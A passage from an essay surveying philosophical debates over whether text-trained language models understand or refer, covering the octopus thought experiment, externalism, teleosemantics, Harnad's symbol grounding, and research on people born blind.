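In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, Reto Gubelmann (2024) argues that this second gap is not a problem about meaning. He adds two people to the story of the octopus, C and D, who also live on islands and write to each other by cable. They have become world-class at fending off bears with sticks and discuss nothing else. The octopus listens to them as well as to A and B, and when A calls for help, he can give excellent advice, though he has still never seen a stick. According to Gubelmann, the octopus only needed to read different messages and did not need any new kind of input.

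This is a good answer to the bear example as Bender and Koller told it. But they wanted A's emergency to be new, and C and D have made it routine. If A had only a fishing net, the octopus would have to apply what he had read about sticks, bears and nets to a case that nobody had discussed. His success would depend on how well he generalizes, which we can't determine from either version of the story.

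Gubelmann then asks what is left of the complaint if the octopus gives good advice and someone still insists that he doesn't understand "stick". If theorists changed their minds about meaning, an engineering problem would remain, because the system would still be unable to do something, but Gubelmann thinks the symbol grounding problem would disappear. That problem came from a theory, associated with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, that the mind computes with the symbols of an inner language called Mentalese. Nobody uses Mentalese in public, so no custom gives its symbols a meaning, and one has to ask what connects them to the world.

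English is different because a community uses it and has norms for using it correctly. English speakers can use "this is a dog" to make a claim about an animal, but they have no use for "tkr br drkg". On this view, the norms are the meaning, and a model can infer them from the patterns they leave in what people write. Gubelmann sees no reason to think that the model has a Mentalese that would bring the old problem back.

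Gubelmann admits that evidence of such inner symbols would reopen the question. One argument against such symbols was that language models did badly at systematic reasoning, such as drawing valid deductions. Models have become much better at this since 2024, which weakens this argument, though good deductions don't prove that there are symbols inside. Gubelmann also cites the successes of ChatGPT, but it went through post-training, so we can learn little from them about text-only models.

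A more serious difficulty is that many norms of use are about things as well as words. It is correct to say "this is a dog" while pointing at a dog and incorrect while pointing at a goat. A text-only model can learn that English speakers have this norm and state it perfectly, but it can't check whether anyone is obeying it. The theory therefore moves the question of how words connect to things into the norms without removing it. Gubelmann, however, leaves open whether language models understand meaning and argues only that the symbol grounding problem is no reason to deny it.

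### Several ways to understand "door"

Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) argue in *The Singleton Fallacy* that the dispute wrongly treats understanding as a single thing. Someone may know how to use the word "door" correctly in sentences, or how to pick out a door in a room. Someone else may see that a person carrying a heavy load who shouts "door!" wants help, and open it. People ordinarily count all of these abilities as understanding, but a person can have one without the others. A neighbor might misread the request and take the load instead of opening the door, which would still meet the need.

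A text-only model is built to acquire the first of these abilities. But Sahlgren and Carlsson, who wrote the paper at the Swedish research institute RISE, argue that this ability covers more than word order, because people use language to record facts, opinions and experiences. In their words, "learning from language is learning about our world". In their version of the octopus thought experiment, the octopus instead spends twenty years reading Internet traffic from a transatlantic cable. It then seems quite possible that he could say something sensible about bears and sticks.

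They also argue that meanings must affect the words people choose, since otherwise nobody could communicate, and that a learner can pick up these effects from the words. This holds where different meanings lead to different wording, but it doesn't help when the same words serve two purposes, as when a sentence could be either a request or a physiotherapist's question.

Sahlgren and Carlsson acknowledge that a model that has learned only from text could not recognize a real bear or a real pair of sticks, or follow an instruction to do a backflip. They still believe that in principle it could master language about as well as a person. By "mastery" they must mean mainly the ability to use words with other words, so Bender and Koller could agree with much of this but decline to call such mastery understanding.

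### Shut in the National Library of Thailand

Bender later put the reader in the octopus's place. In the version given in the talk *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting* (Bender, 2023), you are alone in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time and food. Someone has removed every document that contains pictures or any writing other than Thai. Bender asks whether you could learn Thai, and if so, how.

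An illustrated encyclopedia would help, but it is gone. You could look for short sequences that keep recurring and guess that they serve a grammatical function, like "the" and "of" in English. You could also look for a book that is obviously a translation of one you know well. Bender concludes that only strategies that bring in outside information work.

The library story improves on the octopus story because it doesn't depend on an emergency or on the hearer's beliefs. A person in the library also has advantages over a text-only model, namely a first language and a life outside the library.

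But you can't read the title and there is no picture on the cover, so you would have to recognize the translation from patterns in the text. You might notice, say, that one name occurs in all thirty chapters and another vanishes after the third, and that this fits a novel you remember. The memory comes from outside the library, as Bender requires, but the pattern in the Thai text makes it useful, and one match could give you the meanings of hundreds of words. If the pages are numbered in Thai digits, you could learn those in an afternoon. So the example fits Bender's concession that a toehold could take a learner a long way. A person's sense that the task would be hopeless is also not proof that it is, because it is hard to imagine reading a whole library as thoroughly as a machine can.

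### One pattern, many worlds

Even someone who knew all the relations between Thai words would face a logical problem, because a pattern of relations between words can fit many different worlds, and can fit the same world in many ways. The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem against Bertrand Russell in 1928, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam revived it half a century later.

We can pair every coconut with a different pebble and reinterpret English so that "coconut" applies to those pebbles, and "grows on" holds between a pebble and a palm whenever the paired coconut grows on that palm. If we reinterpret "hard", "brown", "falls" and the rest in the same way, every sentence that was true before is still true, including "Coconuts grow on palms". "Pebbles don't grow on trees" is also true under the new interpretation, so it doesn't work as an objection.

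The construction works in general. Let an interpretation $I$ assign an object to each name and a set of pairs to each relation word, and let $\pi$ be any rule that swaps objects one for one. Then define

$$I'(n)=\pi(I(n)), \qquad I'(R)=\{(\pi(x),\pi(y)) : (x,y)\in I(R)\}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are names, the pair $(I'(a), I'(b))$ belongs to $I'(R)$ exactly when $(I(a), I(b))$ belongs to $I(R)$. The two interpretations therefore make the same sentences true, although every name's referent can differ between them.

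*Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis, 1984) explains that relations between words can give new words referents when older words already refer to things. Suppose a detective proposes that two people, "Jack the Ripper" and "Jill the Slasher", committed certain murders together. If there is such a couple, both names acquire referents at once, through their relations to older words and to each other. Trouble arises only if one tries to introduce the entire vocabulary this way, because with no older words to rely on, almost any world will fit almost any theory.

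Adding more text does not solve the problem. A sentence such as "the word 'coconut' refers to the fruit that caused people to use it" doesn't help, because "refers", "fruit" and "caused" are open to reinterpretation too. David Lewis argued that something must actually restrict what words refer to, whether or not anyone has described it. Many philosophers would look for this restriction in the causes of people's words. Lewis himself favored one that comes from the things referred to. Some classes, such as silver things, follow real similarities in nature, while others are as arbitrary as an object made up of a sparrow, a shoe and the coffee in a cup. An interpretation is better if it matches words to natural classes, which counts heavily against one that makes "grows on" a strange relation between pebbles and palms.

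The argument applies to people as much as to computers, since no one's descriptions alone fix what their words refer to. Lewis's restriction doesn't require eyes or hands, so if it is right, it could also narrow down what a text-only model's words refer to.

### Richer patterns and a few fixed points

Once we have decided which relations in the world count, a richer pattern of relations between words fits fewer things. Suppose similarity is the only relation that counts, and the words are "coconut", "palm" and "crab". "Coconut" and "palm" have a similarity of 0.8, and each has a similarity of 0.3 to "crab". Of the six ways to match the words to the three kinds of thing, two fit these numbers perfectly, because swapping "coconut" and "palm" leaves the similarities unchanged. If someone shows the octopus a palm and names it, the octopus can also work out which thing "coconut" refers to.

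Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, examined how this works with real data. They used one set of vectors based on which words occur together in text and another based on which things occur together in photographs. For a given matching of words to things, they measured how well the similarities between words agreed with the similarities between things. They then checked whether matchings with better agreement were more accurate. With 10 concepts, which allow 3,628,800 matchings, the correlation between agreement and accuracy was only 0.16. It rose to 0.67 with 30 concepts, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300.

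Mistakes between similar concepts are the hardest to detect. Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as pear and apple, reduced the agreement by an average of 0.16 percent, against 1.31 percent for swaps between groups, such as pear and violin. So the pattern might be enough to identify a coconut as a fruit long before it was enough to distinguish coconuts from mangos. Some wrong matchings scored better than the correct one. If all concepts were equally similar, the method would have no basis for choosing a matching.

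Roads and Love already knew the correct matching and tested whether the score pointed toward it, which is easier than finding it among a vast number of possible matchings. Most of their analysis also relied on photographs whose contents people had already labelled, so people had done part of the work of dividing the pictures into things. The result is still good evidence that the two patterns share a great deal of structure.

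Matching words to things is much easier when a few of the pairs are already known. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes an experiment by Aho and colleagues in which a program that knew some links between words and images had to match two new words to two new images, using only their similarities to the words and images it knew. It was right roughly 80 percent of the time with about 21 known concepts, and about 90 percent with 83. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the task was much easier than identifying a coconut among thousands of objects. Still, the result supports the view that a learner needs outside help with only some of its words.

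None of this answers Newman and Putnam on their own terms, because these programs are built on the assumption that similarity between words should correspond to similarity between things. A word can also have matching places in two patterns without referring to anything. As Ramidi and Scharp point out, "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in English, its Portuguese equivalent has the same kind of neighbors, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters. This is consistent with the view of Piantadosi and Hill, who consider "dragon" a perfectly meaningful word, but it means that the pattern alone can't show whether a word refers to anything.

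The matching experiments also need pictures, and a text-only system has none, so it cannot point to a coconut however much it has read. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks this part of the concept, but they compare him to people who don't know that water is H<sub>2</sub>O. "Water" meant something before anyone discovered its composition, and the discovery added to the existing concept. The comparison is a fair reason not to treat meaning as all or nothing. But people who had never heard of hydrogen could still find water and drink it, so they already had the part of the concept that the octopus lacks.

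## The view that a model's words refer because of where they came from

The octopus has never seen a coconut, but he picked up the word "coconut" from two people who had cracked coconuts open. Many philosophers think this kind of history determines what a word refers to. If so, a text-only model may inherit the connection between the word and the fruit from the people who wrote the text, without having to work out from patterns in the text which things are coconuts.

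### Elms, Aristotle and a planet without water

Externalism about reference is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam argued for it in the 1970s, using himself as an example. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and everything he knew about elms was also true of beeches. But when he said "elm" he was still talking about elms, and if he had called a beech an elm, he would have been wrong. He could rely on other people to know the difference, an arrangement he called the division of linguistic labor.

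Putnam also imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is another compound, XYZ, instead of H<sub>2</sub>O. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet people on Earth were talking about H<sub>2</sub>O and people on the other planet about XYZ, because those were the liquids around them when they learned and used the word.

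Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names in *Naming and Necessity*. Somebody names a baby Aristotle, people who know him pass the name on, and after more than two thousand years of teachers and copyists it reaches a student. The student may believe only that Aristotle taught Alexander the Great. If historians found that another man had taught Alexander, the student's belief would be false, but the name would still refer to Aristotle and not to the other man.

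This suggests an answer to the pebble interpretation of English in the previous section. Pebbles can fit the pattern of sentences about coconuts, but they had nothing to do with how people came to use the word "coconut".

### Luke's message and the ants

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied externalism to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). Suppose your friend Luke reads "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in an article and texts you the sentence. It is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this, and it is the only thing Luke believes about Peano. But Luke has still said something about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. If some wandering ants happened to leave a trail in the shape of the same sentence, they wouldn't have said anything about anyone.

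Mandelkern and Linzen think a model's output is more like Luke's message than the ants' trail. The name "Peano" is in the training text because people wrote about Peano, and the model got the name from them, as Luke did. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, quotes their claim that a model's inputs are strings "with certain natural histories that connect them to their referents". The model has never met Peano and couldn't recognize him, but the same is true of Luke. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude only that this history may be enough for reference. Their argument doesn't depend on images or post-training, so it covers text-only models such as GPT-3.

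Whether a model's words refer matters for checking its output. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject much of the argument, but they point out that if "Peano" in a model's output refers to nobody, the sentence "Peano taught in Bologna" would be false only under a reader's interpretation. People who check a model's biography of Peano for mistakes would then be comparing interpretations, because the text itself would be neither right nor wrong.

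### Do words refer, or only people?

Baggio and Murphy first object that externalism covers only a narrow class of words, mainly names and terms for natural kinds such as water. "Democracy" and "love" also have histories, but these lead back to people's concepts rather than to an object that somebody once named. What "us" refers to depends on whom the speaker has in mind. What "here" refers to depends on where the speaker is, and it isn't clear where a language model is when it writes the word. So even if a model's "Peano" refers to Peano, most of its other words may not refer in the same way.

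That is a fair limit on the argument, though a model's use of "here" may still refer. A sign on a hiking trail that reads "You are here" picks out a place. But someone put the sign there for walkers to read, and it is unclear whether a model's words also need someone who intends them for a reader.

Baggio and Murphy also object that models don't work with words. GPT-4's tokenizer splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", which has no history of use as a unit. This objection is weaker, because a telegraph turns "Peano" into dots and dashes, and the name received at the other end still refers to Peano.

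Their main objection comes from internalism, the view that meaning depends on the mind and not on ties between words and things. On this view, words are instructions to the systems in the brain that handle thought and planning, and people can communicate because these systems are similar enough from one person to the next. Baggio and Murphy ask the reader to imagine John and James chasing each other. We might say that John chased James athletically but not skillfully, and that James chased John skillfully but unathletically. If both sentences describe a single event, then that event was both skillful and unskillful, which is impossible. They conclude that the sentences reflect how people think about the event. (An externalist could reply that there were two chases.)

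Baggio and Murphy therefore follow the philosopher P. F. Strawson in holding that it is people who refer, not words. They say that although Luke's message and the ants' trail present the same marks, we react differently to the message because we suspect an intention behind it. They seem to confuse why we react differently with what makes the two different. If a virus on Luke's phone had produced the message, the reader would still suspect an intention, but mistakenly, so the reader's reaction cannot be what distinguishes the message from the trail. Luke's own intention could be, and Baggio and Murphy say elsewhere that it is. They add that language models cannot form such intentions.

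As a compromise, they also accept that a model's summary of physics papers is about electrons in the same sense as it would be if a person had written it, although the model itself refers to nothing. This addresses the practical worry about whether readers can call the summary true or false. After that concession, the two sides disagree more about whether to call this reference than about what models write.

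### Must a link in the chain intend anything?

According to Kripke, a name keeps its reference only if the person who receives it "intend[s] when he learns it to use it with the same reference" as the person it came from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark got the name from the chain but is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. Ostertag concludes that, for Kripke, a causal history without this intention is not enough for reference.

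Ostertag adds that history alone doesn't narrow down the referent enough. The history of "water" leads back to H<sub>2</sub>O, but oxygen was present wherever H<sub>2</sub>O was. History can explain why the word refers to H<sub>2</sub>O and not to XYZ, which was never around, but it can't explain why the word doesn't refer to oxygen. Leaving the matter to chemists doesn't help much, because their usage varies too. A chemist who wants more warm water for a bath will accept the usual mix of isotopes, but will use the word more strictly in an experiment sensitive to isotopes. To know which use to follow, speakers need the kind of beliefs that Mandelkern and Linzen hoped to do without.

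This is a problem for a theory of how words first get their referents, but a model may not need to solve it. If English speakers have somehow settled that "water" refers to H<sub>2</sub>O, later users can take over the word, just as Luke can use "Peano" without knowing how Peano got his name. The model must still meet whatever condition there is for taking over a word, so the aardvark example raises a bigger difficulty than the oxygen example.

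Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models have the required intentions, or if reference doesn't require deferring to earlier users, but has doubts about both. Mandelkern and Linzen leave it open whether models have intentions. The second possibility looks more promising, because people rarely form a separate intention to keep a name's reference. A child who hears about Napoleon at school goes on using the name, and would break the chain only by deciding to use it for something else, such as an aardvark. A text-only model makes no such decision, and it is trained to use "Napoleon" as the writers did. If people stay in the chain by default, so might a model. Kripke's example doesn't settle whether the intention is required, because the aardvark's owner both lacks it and decides to change the reference.

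Names that several things share are harder for this view to explain. Uses of "Paris" in the training text trace back both to the capital of France and to a town in Texas. A speaker's intention determines which one they mean, but a model would need something else to determine this. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts externalism but argues that a chain of uses doesn't explain how a model selects among the many things associated with an expression. Rhee looks for the explanation in internal states that vary with context. A mention of Dallas, for example, could put the model in a different state from a mention of the Seine.

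A model may also invent a name, such as one for a fault it has just found in a program, and that name has no earlier use from which to inherit a reference. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. So for some words we have to look at what happens inside the model as well as where it got them.

### Carrying information because it is useful

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask when an internal state of a model is about something in the world, and hold that the model's words get their reference from such states. In their view, the state must carry information about the thing, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it because carrying that information led to success.

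Tree rings carry information about past rainfall, but they can't be mistaken about it, so carrying information isn't enough for meaning. Selection makes mistakes possible by giving things functions they can fail to perform. Hearts exist today because past hearts kept animals alive by pumping blood, so pumping blood is a heart's function, and a heart that stops has failed to perform it. Similarly, evolution kept some cells in the brain's visual cortex because they responded to edges. When one of these cells fires and there is no edge, it has misrepresented what is in front of the eye.

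A text-only model gets its information about coconuts from what people write. Text also preserves some of the order of events, as in Caesar's "Veni, vidi, vici". Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this indirect connection is enough for a model's words to refer, because people constantly rely on such connections too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it. In a 2026 blog post, however, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a model differs substantially from living things because it depends on people's accounts for everything.

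The selection condition is harder to meet, because next-word prediction doesn't favor the truth. If a web page says Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model gets a lower penalty for predicting "Sydney" than for predicting "Canberra". A state that training selected only for predicting the next word would have the function of tracking what people write.

### Rewarding true answers

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that post-training can supply the missing function, at least when it rewards factual accuracy. They use the example of direct preference optimization, a method that learns straight from pairs of answers. Let $x$ be the question "What is the capital of Australia?", $y^+$ the answer that a judge prefers ("Canberra") and $y^-$ the other answer ("Sydney"). Training adjusts the model to reduce the penalty

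$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{P(y^+\mid x)}{P_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{P(y^-\mid x)}{P_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

$P$ is the model's current probability of giving an answer, and $P_0$ is its probability of giving that answer before this stage. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behavior. The penalty falls as "Canberra" becomes more probable relative to "Sydney".

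Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that, over many such questions, the internal states that lead to true answers acquire the function of tracking the facts. The model can still give a false answer, which means that some state has failed to perform its function, like the brain cell that fires when there is no edge. The argument applies only to subjects on which the judges rewarded accuracy, although rewards for being helpful may work in a similar way, since advice helps only if it works in the real world.

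Facts about Australia enter the formula only through the judge's choice, however, and a judge who thinks that Sydney is the capital will train the model to say so. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who choose the more truthful answer, but real judges can only choose the answer they believe is more truthful. So it is unclear whether training selects states for tracking the facts or for tracking the judges' opinions. The two usually agree, especially if the judges look things up. Rewards based on automatic checks support the theory better, because whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

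The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that post-training isn't what made language models impressive, so it would be odd if such a marginal procedure determined whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system has content is a separate matter from how impressive it is. Simple organisms have internal states with content, and a complicated system might produce impressive output without any such states.

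This answers Grindrod, but Coelho Mollo and Millière's own thought experiment, "Swamp LLM", shows a drawback of separating the two. In it, a model's random starting parameters happen to be exactly those of a trained model, so both would respond to every prompt in the same way. They say the untrained model's states don't refer to anything, because no training selected them, though even brief training would begin to change that. So once we know a model's parameters, knowing whether its words refer in this sense tells us nothing more about what it can do.

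### Football scores, photographs and robots

More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that text prediction can sometimes meet the selection condition without post-training. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. Writers can report the same football score in thousands of ways, for example. A model needs fewer parameters to track the score and predict the reports from it than to memorize every report, so training would favor a state that tracks the score. They expect this only in limited domains, ideally ones with strict rules, and their main evidence comes from models trained on the moves of board games.

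Since a text-only model can meet both conditions, Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that reference doesn't require images or a body, although Harnad thought a connection to the senses was essential. They also argue that images and a body aren't enough. CLIP, a vision-language model from 2021, learned to match photographs with their captions, but Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this gave its states any function beyond the matching. Other systems add a vision component to a finished language model and leave the language model's parameters unchanged, so any reference the language model has comes from its earlier training.

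The same goes for SayCan, a 2022 robot system whose language model broke requests down into steps the robot could carry out. The developers didn't train the model further on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's body didn't change what the model's states were for.

The verdict on SayCan follows from the theory, but the one on CLIP is less convincing. The right caption for a photograph depends on what the photograph shows, so a state that tracks dogs helps a model match "two dogs on a beach" reliably, just as keeping track of the score helps it predict football reports. If predicting text can select for such states, matching pictures with captions presumably can too.

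In their 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the most interesting cases are now robots whose training links perception, action and success. Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series learn from images, language, the positions of the robot's parts and records of its movements. Training selects at least some of their states because these help the robot choose actions that have the intended effect.

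Systems that combine a language model with memory, tools and planning raise the separate question of what has the content. It could be the language model, the planning module or the whole loop in which the system uses its tools. Coelho Mollo and Millière think different parts may acquire content through different histories.

They also take seriously the idea that a model's contents could be "alien", because a model may divide up the world in ways that help with prediction or reward but match no human concept. On this point their view can differ from Mandelkern and Linzen's. If reference depends on a word's history, "coconut" in a model's answer refers to coconuts because the English word does, but if it depends on the state that produced the word, that state might track an odd category that includes coconuts, palm oil and beach holidays.

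### Borrowed grounding

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with this view that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but considers the grounding problem unsolved. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, go further and argue that models get around the problem rather than solve it, by using text written by people who had already connected their words to the world.

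They compare two ways of answering a question. A person can consult reliable texts and interpret them, or can give the question to a model and interpret its output. For a person in situation $h$, let $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ be the set of claims that a well-informed person could draw from the texts, and $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ the set of claims that people read in the model's output. The output is sound if

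$$P_{\text{AI}}(h)\subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h).$$

A hallucination is a claim in $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ that is missing from $P_{\text{human}}(h)$. If the model answers a question about photosynthesis with "light, carbon dioxide and soil", soil is a hallucination. Their diagram of the two routes has an arrow for experience from people to the world, but none from the model.

Floridi and colleagues use the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" to explain the difference between a person and a model. A person who asserts it makes a claim about a city, and facts about the city can show the claim to be wrong. They think a model learns only that people say this, and only rearranges what people have said. They argue against Coelho Mollo and Millière that "inheritance is not possession", meaning that even if some of a model's states track the world, they do so only through what human authors have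 already done.

The mathematics doesn't independently support this conclusion, because Floridi and colleagues drew the diagram without an arrow from the model to the world. Both sides agree that a text-only model is connected to the world through people. They disagree about whether borrowed reference is still reference, and on that question the uranium example favors Coelho Mollo and Millière. Floridi and colleagues themselves list maps and documents among the ways a person learns about Paris, so people who have never been there have also borrowed their connection to it.

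People don't borrow everything, though. Someone who reads about uranium has handled other metals and knows what heaviness is. Harnad made a similar distinction between learning a second language from a dictionary and learning a first one. Floridi and colleagues therefore need to show that a system that only borrows cannot refer. The case for this is stronger with "heavy" than with "Peano", because lifting heavy things may well help Luke understand "heavy", but it is hard to see how it helps him refer to a dead mathematician.

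Floridi and colleagues say that a partial solution would require the system to develop its own connections to the world, for instance through a robot's sensors, images, or training in an environment that responds to its actions. By that standard, many current systems have at least some claim to a partial solution, because they learned from images as well as text. Floridi and colleagues object that such systems still process only digital representations of sensor data. But a cochlear implant also processes sound digitally, and its wearer can hear a dog bark and talk about that dog.

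### Reference without a mind

Neither Mandelkern and Linzen's argument nor Coelho Mollo and Millière's implies that a language model has a mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that models understand, and they add that having states with content doesn't entail being conscious. For example, the brain cells that respond to edges represent edges without knowing anything about them.

In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, Wojciech Kryszak objected that engineers also tune ordinary automatic controllers, such as the one that keeps an oven at a set temperature, so that their internal states lead to successful behavior. Kryszak asked how a language model differs from such a controller. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the controller has an internal state that refers to the oven's temperature. Reference would then be very common, and it would be clear that having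 it implies little else about a system.

If a word can inherit its reference, Bender and Koller's fourth premise is much weaker, because the link between words and things comes with the words and the model doesn't have to work it out. But Bender and Koller's definition of meaning also involves communicative intent, which Coelho Mollo and Millière deliberately set aside. The octopus's word "coconut" might therefore refer to coconuts even if he isn't trying to tell A anything when he writes "Cool idea, great job!"

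## The view that meaning needs perception, action and other people

Stevan Harnad thinks a learner needs sensorimotor grounding before its words can refer to anything. He compared learning from symbols alone to learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary, and he doesn't think a model can inherit the meaning of "coconut" from people who have cracked coconuts open. In *Language writ large* (Harnad, 2025), written as a dialogue with GPT-4, he admits he is surprised by what the system can do, but tells it that none of its words are grounded.

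On his account, people must learn some words directly before they can learn others from descriptions. A child finds out which things are food partly by trying to eat them, and learns from the results which features to look for. Once the child can tell food from other things, learning the word for it is trivial. A child who knows the words "horse" and "stripes" can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

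Harnad and his co-workers calculated how many words a reader must already know to learn the rest from a dictionary. They drew an arrow from each word in a definition to the word it defines, leaving out words like "if", which have uses but no referents. "An apple is a round, red fruit" produces arrows from "round", "red" and "fruit" to "apple". The arrows often form loops. If a dictionary defines "coconut" as the fruit of a certain palm, and that palm as the tree that bears coconuts, a reader who knows neither can't learn them from the definitions, but a reader who knows the palm from climbing it can learn "coconut".

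A reader who has directly learned some of the dictionary's words with referents can learn all the others from definitions if no definitions among those others form a circle. At least one of the unlearned words then has a definition made up entirely of words the reader knows. Once the reader has learned it, another word can be learned the same way, and so on through the dictionary. The smallest set of directly learned words that works has about 1,000 words. Many different sets of that size would work, and all of them lie within a core of about a tenth of the dictionary.

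A chatbot has learned none of these words directly, so Harnad concludes that it can't learn any indirectly either. It can still explain new words to people, as a dictionary can, because only the person reading a definition needs to know what its words refer to.

The calculation shows how few words have to be learned from something other than definitions, but not how they have to be learned. Harnad insists that this takes action. He says that taking in images and naming what they show is not enough, because knowing a category means being able to do the right thing with its members. But in the dialogue with GPT-4, he counts naming as one of the things a learner might have to do. A model that learns to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of wolves, with a correction after each mistake, is also learning a category by trial and error. It may learn less about dogs than it would by living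 with one, but it is hard to see why this should not count as grounding at all.

### A test in words and a test with hands

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Harnad calls this test T2. His own test, T3, adds everything that people can do with the things they talk about. A machine that can discuss red mugs must also be able to find one, pick it up and rinse it as well as a person could.

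A language model without a body can attempt only T2, the text-only Turing Test. Harnad, in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, says that such models pass T2 by cheating, with "a superhuman database of crib notes" from people whose own words are grounded. Whether this is cheating depends on what the test is for. Harnad wants a machine that would explain how people can talk, and people learn to talk without reading most of what humanity has written. Someone who wants to know only whether a model's word "mug" refers to mugs has less reason to object to the model's use of all that text.

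Harnad also uses T3 to answer Searle's Chinese room argument. The man in the room can carry out any program, but doing so can't make him a robot, because a robot also consists of cameras and motors. Harnad therefore thinks Searle's argument works against a machine that passes T2 but not against one that passes T3.

### From the radio to other people

*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) divides the sources a learner can draw on into five "world scopes". The first is a single prepared collection of text, and the second is the text of the whole Internet. The third adds perception, the fourth adds bodily action and the fifth adds social life. The paper's slogans are that you can't learn language from the radio, from a television or by yourself.

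They illustrate the first four scopes by asking whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A learner with a small collection of text may know only that the words are nouns for things people can hold. A learner with web text may also know that oranges and baseballs roll. A learner that has also watched videos may know which squashes more easily, but may misjudge how much force this takes, because people treat baseballs so roughly. A learner that has handled all three knows that an orange has about the same weight and texture as a baseball, but has a peel and is edible, like a banana.

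Most of this is also in print, since anyone can read that oranges have peel or look up the weight of a baseball. Bisk and colleagues have a better argument, based on what they call reporting bias. Writers leave out what they expect readers to have seen for themselves, so text may record the most ordinary facts least. They expected that even a learner with endless video couldn't say whether a ceramic plate or a paper plate makes a better frisbee, because it had never thrown anything. But people do write about throwing plates, and a reader who knows some physics could work out an answer. Researchers therefore have to check case by case whether a fact is missing from text.

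Their fifth scope concerns what people use words for. In an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin, somebody has written "BULL" on a fence in a large field. Readers have to realize that the word is a warning about a bull on the other side. Bisk and colleagues think a learner can fully discover such purposes only by saying things to people and finding out what happens.

Research on joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and are aware of doing so together, supports the related point that seeing an object while hearing its name may not be enough for a child to learn the word. Bisk and colleagues cite work on joint attention by the psychologist Dare Baldwin, and Bender and Koller cite the study in which toddlers failed to learn a word from a voice behind a screen. Those toddlers could see the object, but they needed some sign that the speaker was talking about it.

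A model trained on captioned photographs benefits from joint attention without taking part in it. Whoever wrote the caption "two dogs on a beach" was describing that photograph, so the pairing already contains the information that the toddlers had to gather from the speaker's behavior. A model trained on photographs and unrelated text, as in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, doesn't get this information.

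### What people born blind know about appearances

People born blind don't have great difficulty with words for visible things, so not every such word requires sight. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues had blind and sighted people categorize animals by color, size, height, shape and texture. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that the groups were similar overall, but with clear differences. For example, both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows.

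The same paper describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most of the blind participants named the colors of fruit and vegetables very accurately. But the blind participants didn't use these facts about color when they had to sort the fruit and vegetables into groups.

Blind and sighted people agree more about the colors of natural things, such as bananas, and of artifacts whose color has a function, such as stop signs, than about the colors of other artifacts, according to *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation*. People can learn through language why stop signs should all be the same color, but they can't work out the color of a particular mug from a reason like this, so somebody has to look at it.

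Language may even pass on associations that hardly anyone would think to teach. Sighted people tend to judge that red is heavier than yellow. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from an early age made the same judgment, though less strongly. This suggests that sight strengthens the association but isn't its only source.

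Touch and hearing give blind people less information about animals than about objects they handle. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted participants expressed words through silent gestures. The blind participants produced gestures less often than the sighted ones for animals and for objects that people don't handle, but equally often for objects they do handle. For "banana", participants in both groups might start by pretending to peel one.

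*Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* describes a similar difference in how blind and sighted people judge how alike two things are. The two groups differed more over pairs of animals, such as a crow and a dove, than over pairs of places, such as a swamp and a bay. Yet the brains of people born blind showed a clear specialization for living things. The difference in judgments also needn't mean that blind people understand "crow" less well. Sighted people in industrialized societies rely heavily on appearance when they compare animals, while experts and people who live closer to nature rely more on behavior and ecology.

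So learning a word for something visible doesn't require sight. But these findings don't refute Harnad's main claim, because a blind child still handles thousands of objects, hears where speakers are and learns words in their company. He can say that such a child learns "spoon" directly and "red" indirectly. *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that people often cite the deafblind writer Helen Keller as evidence that language is the best path to humanlike machines. Her case doesn't refute Harnad's claim either, because she had touch, taste and smell, and had not been born deaf or blind.

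### Thinkers without senses

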